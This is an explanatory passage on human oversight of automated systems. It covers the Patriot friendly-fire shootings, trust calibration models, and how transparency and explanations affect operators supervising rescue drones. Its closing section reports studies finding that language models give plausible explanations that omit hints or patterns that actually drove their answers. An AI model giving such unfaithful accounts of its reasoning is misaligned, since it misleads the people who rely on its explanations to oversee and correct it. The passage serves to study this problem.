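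The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted position, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

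The crews had few ways to check the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also lacked good links to other air-defence systems, and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion. The Board judged the displays and software poorly suited to the conditions. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

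The Board's public summary gives no decision times for the crews, and its full report is classified. Hawley says ballistic-missile engagements are often too short for a battery to seek permission from higher command. A general who asked for help after the shootings described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Training made the crews less likely to question the system. According to the Board, the Army had trained them to trust the software. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 he had warned about relying on the automatic mode. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and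 some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied". Bainbridge described this loss of skill through lack of practice.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The director still made a human error by ordering the batteries to prepare without knowing or remembering their mode. The system's design made the error lethal, because an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire. The false track and the misclassified Tornado were technical failures that came before any decision by the crews, and the reduced training was the Army's choice.

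One way to separate human error from design error is to ask whether another competent crew with the same training and displays would have done the same. Another crew probably would have shot down the Tornado too, since Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Blaming the crew's automation bias alone would be misleading if they had no good evidence against the classification and no time to look for any.

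In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding blames the computer malfunction on a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during Patriot's development. He argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. Hawley puts more weight on training and command. Both can be right, because poor development can create a false target and poor training can leave a crew unable to recognise that it is false.

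### Remedies and their costs

After the shootings, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the total training time still too short. There is little evidence that such training works, as none of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people on the automation's first failure. Training also can't make up for a poor display. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors have to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

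A team could also insert artificial failures into real shifts. In the example of one error per 1,000 decisions, adding one artificial failure to every four-hour shift would give the operator about five times as many failures. But about four out of five would be drills, and she might treat real failures as drills too. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting the computer if it appears that the computer itself is failing more often.

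Another remedy is to leave some decisions to the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control of weapon release. The pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than they did under full automation. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs made people check the machine's output themselves, and that some explanations could increase misplaced trust.

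This takes up the operator's time. In the earlier fan-out example, adding five seconds to each 15-second visit so that she can confirm a decision lowers the estimate from seven drones to between five and six. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

A third approach is to vary how much the machine does. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance. The software could instead give the operator more work when she is idle and take some back when she is overloaded. Bainbridge suggested a simpler version, having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Alerts are a milder way to regain an operator's attention. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues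 (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested people in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted much of the time but might not suit those who could stay focused.

Changing the level of automation also gives the operator one more thing to track. The Patriot commanders put their launchers on standby to regain some control, but the tactical director then gave an order whose effect depended on the batteries' mode. If the rescue operator flies drone 3 by hand for ten minutes to stay in practice, she has to remember which drones are still on automatic before she gives the next order.

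## How does trust in a machine form, and when is it calibrated?

The rescue operator hasn't looked at drone 4 for ten minutes. An observer couldn't tell whether she trusts it or drone 2 has kept her too busy to look. Researchers therefore separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. She trusts drone 4 if she expects it to help her find the hiker, even though she can't be sure it will and has something to lose if it doesn't. She relies on it when she accepts its reports unchecked or leaves it to fly by itself. Whether it deserves her trust or reliance depends on its trustworthiness, meaning how well it can do the job.

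*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust that most later researchers use and describes how trust leads to reliance. An operator forms beliefs about a drone from what she has seen and heard about it. Those beliefs shape her trust, which shapes what she intends to do, and she then does it if circumstances allow. She might fly by hand despite trusting the autopilot because switching it on takes longer than the job, or rely on an autopilot she distrusts because she has four other drones to watch. Her confidence in her own flying also affects whether she relies on it. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation.

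### Matching trust to the machine

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, trace the idea of calibration to Bonnie Muir. In 1987 she wrote that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. Take the software that picks warm shapes out of the drones' pictures:

| How often the detector is right | How often the operator expects it to be right | Result |
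|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | Over-trust: she skips checks that she needs to make |
| 90% | 90% | Calibrated trust, at least on average |
| 95% | 70% | Under-trust: she repeats work the detector has done well |

Lee and See give real cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation went wrong, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

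Trust should also change when the machine's abilities do. If an operator gives almost the same rating to a detector that is right 70 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time, her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Her trust can also be too general to reflect differences between the drone's parts or between conditions. She may have good reason to trust the autopilot more than the detector, and to trust the detector less on a hot afternoon, when the rocks are as warm as a person.

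To make such distinctions she needs more than a record of successes. Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base trust:

- Performance is what the machine does and has done. The detector found eleven of the twelve volunteers who hid during training.
- Process is how it works. It looks for heat, so dense branches can hide a person from it.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present job falls within what they intended. They may have meant it for open hillsides.

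Knowing one of these foundations of trust helps an operator infer the others. If she understands that the detector looks for heat, she can expect it to work poorly under trees before she has seen it fail there. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be more stable when it has several foundations rather than one, so an operator who knows only the detector's score may stop trusting it after one bad afternoon.

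People also differ in how readily they trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say the idea needs more research.

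### Right on average, wrong about this picture

Suppose the detector is right about 97 per cent of pictures of open ground and 62 per cent of pictures of woodland, and four-fifths of the pictures show open ground. Overall, it is right 90 per cent of the time. An operator who expects 90 per cent everywhere is calibrated on average, but she trusts the detector slightly too little over open ground and far too much over woodland, where the hiker may be.

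Cancro and colleagues make the same point about a system that scored 99 per cent in testing. A user can't tell from that score whether the system is wrong about the case in front of her, or even whether that case resembles the ones in the test.

Researchers now often study "appropriate reliance" for this reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on it. A person relies appropriately if she can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

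Two operators can trust a machine equally, follow it equally often and still get very different results. Suppose each of them sees 100 pictures, decides whether each shows a person, and accepts 90 of the detector's answers. The detector is right 90 times. The first operator has no idea which answers are wrong, so on average she accepts 81 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Only one of the ten answers she reverses was wrong, so she ends up with 82 right. The second operator accepts 88 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and ends up with 96 right. The first operator would have got 90 right by accepting everything. She needs some sign of which pictures are doubtful, such as a confidence figure beside each one, provided that the figure matches how often the detector is right.

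### A hundred trials with four drones

Trust changes with experience, and a questionnaire at the end of an experiment can't show how. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance mission. The participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' pictures for threats, but could open only one of the two displays at a time. A threat detector with its reliability set at 70, 80 or 90 per cent helped them. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

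Guo and Yang's model treats trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences. Mathematically, trust after each trial follows a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, fix its shape, and its mean is the predicted trust:

predicted trust = a / (a + b)

A success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and a failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before the first trial. Guo and Yang estimated the starting values and weights separately for each participant and found that most gave failures more weight than successes.

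For example, suppose an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust is 8/10 = 0.80. Let a success weigh 1 and a failure 3; these weights are illustrative, not estimates from the experiment. After one success, her trust rises to 9/11 = 0.82. If a failure follows, it falls to 9/14 = 0.64, and she then needs 14 successes in a row to get back to 0.82.

Someone with more experience loses less trust after the same failure. After 100 successes from the same starting point, her trust would be 108/110 = 0.98, and one failure would lower it only to 108/113 = 0.96. That small drop is sensible if the failure was bad luck, but if the detector has broken, five failures in a row would still leave her trust at 108/125 = 0.86. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant reliability, so it describes how people learn about a machine with constant reliability better than how they should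 respond when that reliability has just changed.

After many trials, predicted trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability, *r*, and the two weights:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the weights above, trust in a 90 per cent reliable detector settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. It would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures had equal weight. People who weigh failures heavily don't necessarily trust too little, because a trust rating of 0.75 isn't a forecast that the detector will be right 75 per cent of the time, and a missed hiker may deserve more weight than a correct detection.

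To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's ratings from the other 38 people's data plus the participant's own first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models, because the researchers left out information about the operators' behaviour, such as when they intervened, that the original designs used.

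Some people didn't fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust ratings kept swinging, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported very low trust almost all the time. If a disbeliever joins the rescue team, a long run of good searches may not change her mind.

### False alarms and misses

The model also assumes that the operator learns at once whether the detector was right. In a real search, she can look at a false alarm and see that it is a deer. But when the detector misses a hiker, it shows her no alert, so she may never count the miss as a failure.

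A detector might check 1,000 pictures, ten of which show a person. At a sensitive setting, it marks nine of the ten and also 50 empty pictures. It classifies 94.9 per cent of the pictures correctly, but only nine of its 59 alerts are real. At a stricter setting, it marks six of the ten and five empty pictures. Its accuracy rises to 99.1 per cent and more than half its alerts are real, but it misses four people instead of one. An operator who judges the detector by its alerts will trust the stricter setting more.

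Researchers who study alarms generally expect false alarms and misses to affect different behaviour. False alarms make people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them. Misses that people discover make them less willing to assume that no alert means no problem, so they go back to watching the video themselves. These effects can overlap. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that false alerts are conspicuous, so they may reduce trust in the whole system and make people depend on its advice less.

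The same paper also describes an opposite effect. When a task is hard for the machine, it may also seem hard to the person, who then relies on the machine more, sometimes even when she would do better alone. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compare this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". The rescue operator might do this in the woods, where the detector performs worst and she can barely make out a shape herself.

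### What a colleague says about a drone

An operator may have an opinion of a drone before she has used it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the earlier model to cover trust that passes from one person to another. They asked 15 pairs of people to search simulated sites for threats with two drones, one 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, assigned at random. She then rated that drone and told her teammate the rating, and the teammate updated her own trust in it.

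In the trust inference and propagation (TIP) model, a colleague's report changes the listener's trust in the drone only if the colleague's level of trust differs from the listener's. The model multiplies the difference by the listener's trust in the colleague and by a personal weight. It adds the result to *a* if the colleague trusts the drone more than the listener does, and to *b* if the colleague trusts it less.

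Suppose the operator trusts drone 3 at 6/10 = 0.60 and a colleague reports trusting it at 0.90. If she trusts the colleague at 0.80 and the personal weight is 5, *a* rises by 5 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.2, and her trust in the drone becomes 7.2/11.2 = 0.64. The same report from a colleague she trusts at 0.40 would raise it to 0.62.

TIP matched the participants' ratings better than a version that used only direct experience. The error fell from 0.085 to 0.057 for the more accurate drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the other. Some improvement was likely anyway, because TIP has two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and the researchers measured its fit on the same ratings they used to set those numbers. The model also assumes that teammates report honestly, and it ignores how much experience is behind a report. A report from a volunteer who has flown drone 3 once counts as much as one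 from a volunteer who has flown it for three years, unless the listener trusts the second volunteer more.

### When the robot asks for help

A robot can also affect trust by stopping and asking the operator to take over. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves, while they also had to keep a cursor on a moving ball on another screen. By itself, the robot succeeded in 96 per cent of easy collections and 75 per cent of hard ones. It asked for help at random, in about 10 per cent of easy trials and 30 per cent of hard ones. When it asked, the student fetched the item with a joystick.

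On an 11-point scale, average trust was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.60 after it failed. Trust was lowest, at 6.17, after students had interrupted the robot without being asked, though they may have done so because they already distrusted it.

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. Their equations support a narrower claim, that asking restores low trust when the task is hard and may damage it when the robot should have managed alone. In their model, each trial keeps 92 per cent of the existing trust and adds or subtracts an amount that depends on what happened. A request during a hard task adds 0.52, so trust of 5 rises to 5 × 0.92 + 0.52 = 5.12, but trust of 7 falls to 6.96. A request during an easy task adds only 0.26, which would lower trust from 5 to 4.86.

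Requests for help also affected the students' attention. A robot that had asked for help stood still, so the students could finish with the ball before turning to the robot. When it went ahead by itself, they had to look over to decide whether to stop it. The researchers then designed a robot that asked for help in hard trials when it estimated that the student's trust was low, or that the student was neglecting the ball to watch the robot. Five people tried it. Their median score was 65.75, against 57 with a robot that never asked, and they interrupted it 16 times instead of 23.

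Five people are too few to settle much, and choosing requests this way has a drawback. If drone 3 requests help partly because the software estimates that the operator distrusts it, she can infer less from the request about whether the drone is in trouble.

### Repairing trust

Trust may not rise when a machine improves. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, describe an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an automated aid went from 50 to 100 per cent reliable over 300 trials for one group, and from 100 to 50 per cent for another. Trust fell in both groups. In a follow-up that started at 70 per cent, trust rose. A machine that starts at 50 per cent reliability may therefore have trouble gaining people's trust later, which is a reason not to give a rescue team an unfinished detector and promise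 that updates will fix it.

*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes trust and reliance as a feedback loop, in which people trust a machine based on how well they perceive it to perform, then rely on it according to that trust. An operator who has switched the detector off can therefore keep distrusting it, because she no longer sees it succeed. Guo and Yang suggest that a robot could detect an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and try to regain it, but they didn't test this.

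Repairing trust is also the wrong aim if the operator is right to distrust the drone. If drone 4's camera is failing, her lower trust is well calibrated, and an apology or a reassuring message would make it less so. The team should find and fix the fault, then let her watch the drone work on pictures whose answers she knows.

### Asking operators or watching them

All the trust figures so far come from people's own ratings. These range from a single slider to the 12-item Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which includes statements of both trust and distrust. Behavioural measures record whether people hand a task to the machine, follow its recommendations, override it or leave it running, and how quickly they respond to its alerts.

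Early work suggested that trust and dependence went together. In a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, took manual control from automation they distrusted, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Later, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more didn't necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters raised a machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

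The US Army's aeromedical laboratory reported an even weaker link. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do four flight-related tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They handed over some tasks more readily than others. When their workload was high, they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on. Changing its reliability from 70 to 90 per cent made no clear difference to how much they used it. But each trial lasted about five minutes, which may be too short for the aviators to notice such a change, and with 17 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

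Holland and colleagues found that people's use of an automated aid changed with its reliability, but their reported trust in it hardly did. Eighty people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. For half of them the aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliable, and for the other half it got worse by the same amount. The first group switched to the aid's answer somewhat more often over time and the second group less often, although neither trend was statistically significant by itself. The researchers suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, which may also explain why trust hardly changed in either group.

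Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people that feedback and got a very different result. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer, made a final choice, learned who had been right and then rated their trust in the AI. The higher their latest rating, the more often they switched to the AI's next answer when they disagreed with it (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95). In one version, doctors making diagnoses accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

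Those correlations overstate how well trust ratings predict an individual's decisions. The researchers pooled all the participants, grouped the decisions by trust rating and compared the averages, which removes most of the variation between decisions. Still, the results needn't contradict the others. A person's rating of a particular assistant, given moments after seeing its latest result, should predict her next decision better than a questionnaire can predict which of 17 pilots will use an autopilot most.

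People can also rely more on a source they trust less because it is easier to consult. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts. A rescue volunteer might likewise accept the detector's label because she doesn't want to bother the team leader over the radio again.

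Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, argue that designers should calibrate people's behaviour rather than their reported trust. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's trust ratings without a matching change in what they did. Their argument is persuasive where safety is at stake, because an operator who wrongly accepts the system's output can harm the hiker however much trust she reports. But trust is hard to infer from behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from people's interactions with an AI, and none could reliably identify when trust was very high or very low.

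Behavioural measures of appropriate reliance also require someone to know the right answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequence of steps. People typically made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could see which correct and incorrect advice changed their minds. But an operator with five drones usually sees the detector's mark before she has formed her own view. During a real search, nobody can tell whether she was right to skip a picture until someone has found the hiker.

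## Do explanations help operators decide when to rely on a machine?

When the detector labels a warm shape as a deer, the label alone gives the operator no way to judge whether it is right. Designers try to help her judge through transparency and explanations. A transparent display shows, throughout the mission, what each drone is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An explanation covers a single decision, such as why the detector labeled this shape a deer, and may appear only when she asks for it. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and one message can serve both purposes. But a display that helps her keep track of five drones may not help her decide whether one of them is wrong.

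### One message at three levels

Many experiments with uncrewed vehicles follow a model from the US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to an "agent", meaning a robot or program that acts with some independence. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and intended actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it works under. Level 3 adds what it predicts, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

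Suppose the rescue operator's screen reads "Drone 3 is turning back". That is level 1, and it gives her no way to judge whether she should stop the drone. The other two levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What | Drone 3 is turning back | Notice that nothing is searching its strip |
| 2. Why | It has 38% of its battery, needs 15–20% to get home against the wind, and must land with at least 18% | Compare this with what she knows, for example that the wind has just dropped |
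| 3. What next | It will land in six minutes with 18–23% left and the northern third of its strip unsearched; its wind estimate is ten minutes old | Send another drone north, or get a newer wind reading |

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only two of the three, the action and the projected outcome. In this example, the operator would learn that drone 3 is turning back and that the north will go unsearched. In a 2017 review for Australia's defence research organisation, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

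Chen and colleagues intended the model to produce calibrated trust, meaning that operators accept the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Transparency should therefore sometimes lower trust. For example, an operator who sees that the wind estimate is ten minutes old has a reason to doubt drone 3's decision. Later experiments scored people on both accepting the agent when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues also expected the extra information to increase workload, at least without a well-designed display.

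### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats in a simulated base defence. For every mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. The students completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked information the student had, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

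The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed projections and their uncertainty, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara's review gives the results, from which the first row follows by subtraction:

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
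|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight recommendations were good, so these rates mean the students made about 68, 80 and 86 per cent of their decisions correctly. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 62.5 per cent of the time. Reasons helped the students both accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the final layer of information helped almost entirely with rejecting bad ones. With more information, the students took no longer to decide and their workload didn't rise.

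This is the best result for transparency, but the conditions favoured it. The information about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, and the students had their own evidence to compare it with. The agent was also wrong far more often than a product would be. If it had been wrong only once in a hundred missions, the best rates in the table would give 89 per cent correct decisions, while accepting everything would give 99 per cent.

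Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from the other projections. All participants saw the agent's reasons, with projections added in some missions and both projections and uncertainty in others. Participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones with the fullest display than with reasons alone. Workload again stayed level, but this time decisions took longer. Participants also found the display with uncertainty the least usable of the three, even though they performed best with it, so a designer who goes by operators' preferences may choose the wrong display.

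### More detail, worse decisions

The benefits don't keep growing as designers add information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews these experiments alongside others with different machines. In one, people monitored a robotic "mule" that carried supplies for soldiers. They understood its reasoning and predicted its next state best when the display included projections, and adding information about uncertainty didn't improve either further.

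In another experiment, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog", and wrongly accepted fewer recommendations. A third group, who saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour, performed about as badly as those given no reason. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened. The group that saw the reason without the report's age performed best and also reported the least trust in the agent.

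In a follow-up to that experiment, participants received information about both routes instead of only the original one. The agent's reasons now made little overall difference, and participants who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them than the others did. An operator who can't see the situation for herself may benefit most from a reason, but she is also least able to tell when it is wrong.

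### When two drones need explaining at once

Supervising several drones adds another problem, because explanations can arrive at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using a search display for four drones. In their first design, a box popped up whenever a drone changed its behaviour and gave the event, the response and the changes in speed and height. When they showed recordings to 26 students who knew about drones, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened together.

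The researchers simplified the display and tested it on 78 crowd workers, who each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In two of the videos, one drone correctly found a person while another wrongly reported mist. Of the crowd workers, 64 per cent followed both events with short labels, such as the event and the drone's response, compared with 48 per cent with the detailed boxes. The groups averaged about 16 people, so a few people could account for that gap, but it fits the participants' most common complaint, that things happened too fast.

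Participants also had little time to check. When one drone reported an event, more than 80 per cent of the crowd workers looked at its video or mentioned wanting to, but when two drones did, only about 20 per cent reported looking at both videos. In another video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experienced participants believed the drone was right.

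Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment can't establish their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse, because it had no videos without an explanation for comparison. People might have trusted the drone just as readily if it had started circling without explaining why. The study does show that an explanation based on a drone's error doesn't by itself protect the operator from that error. The drone's explanation was wrong because the drone had the facts wrong, whereas the agent in Mercado's experiment displayed its reasoning accurately but was missing a fact.

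### Persuasion and checking

Stronger evidence that explanations can mislead comes from outside robotics. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no improvement over showing the system's confidence. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

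Drone experiments have produced mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two in which people who saw more of an agent's reasoning became better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. They also became more likely to agree with the agent in general. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often.

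In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, they could check its answer by solving the maze themselves, so an explanation made little difference. In a hard one, a highlighted route let them see quickly whether the path ran through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. When the explanation was hard to follow, much of that advantage disappeared.

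The rescue operator can apply the same test to the deer. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to search the picture for whatever the detector noticed. If the explanation outlines a pair of antlers, she can check the outline and confirm or reject the label in 3 seconds. If the explanation is a paragraph about body temperature and gait, she spends 10 seconds reading it and still has to search the picture. Bansal's participants were in a similar position: they had to read the review anyway, because highlighted words don't settle whether the reviewer liked the product.

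The 2024 experiment fits this account. Its 131 students each chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, with advice that was right three-quarters of the time. The fuller display listed the conditions the software had considered, such as rain on a vehicle's route, and their expected effect. With much of the necessary calculation in front of them, the students made faster, more accurate decisions and reported less workload. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found similar benefits in a similar task. It also tested feedback that told people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but this didn't improve their decisions. This makes sense if the obstacle is the effort of checking, because telling people to be careful doesn't reduce that effort.

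Most of these participants were students given one recommendation at a time. The few results from other workplaces are mixed. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional ship's navigators using information from a collision-avoidance system. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on process-plant automation. Transparency helped in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where an agent took over whole procedures. An orchestrator that runs a search from launch to landing looks more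 like the agent in the third experiment, which is a reason for caution about applying the students' results to it.

### Robots that predict their own success

A drone could also just estimate how well it will do, without explaining its reasoning. Engineers call this proficiency self-assessment. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested it online with 155 people, who had to get a simulated robot across a map of obstacles, debris and craters. They could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. Driving it themselves slightly reduced their bonus, and falling into a crater ended the task.

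Before some of the tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations of the course. Each simulated run earned points for reaching the goal and lost them for every move and for hitting a crater. The software compared the runs that ended above zero with those that ended below, and turned the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The researchers measured who did the driving with a simple ratio:

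control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot made 30 moves and the person made 10, the ratio is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. The ratio ranges from −1, when the person made every move, to +1, when the robot did.

People did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence, and teams failed less often with these reports than without them. But people also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so they may have avoided some failures only by not finishing the course. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed. For another group, the software picked the confidence label at random, and participants still tended to follow it. They used the reports to decide how much to rely on the robot, but had little basis for judging whether the reports were reliable.

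Showing operators how confident a detector is raises the same problem, because they may reject correct advice when confidence is low. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and overall they did no better than students without the labels. The article on that experiment cites another in which pilots saw how confident a system was in its advice on icing. They were less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed whenever confidence was low, even when the advice was correct.

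Cancro and colleagues distinguish the software's confidence in an answer from uncertainty about whether its training covered that kind of case. A detector trained on summer pictures might be 95 per cent confident that a shape in fresh snow is a rock. A separate check could measure how much the picture differs from the training pictures. If it differs a lot, the 95 per cent means very little, and the operator needs to see a warning next to the number or instead of it.

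### Is the stated reason the real one?

The program that sends drone 3 home can display the numbers it used, so it is easy to ensure that the displayed reason is the true one. A language model explains a plan by producing likely text, as it does with everything it writes, so its account may not match how it produced the plan. Researchers call an account faithful if it does match.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic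 added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned that it had been used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have replaced both, so these percentages are out of date. They also come from exam questions, and a drone planner might do better or worse.

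An unfaithful reason can mislead an operator even when it is true. A language model might choose drone 2 because it came first in all her recent orders, then explain that drone 2 has the best camera. If she checks, she will find that the camera is the best, but she won't learn that the model would have chosen drone 2 even if its camera were broken.

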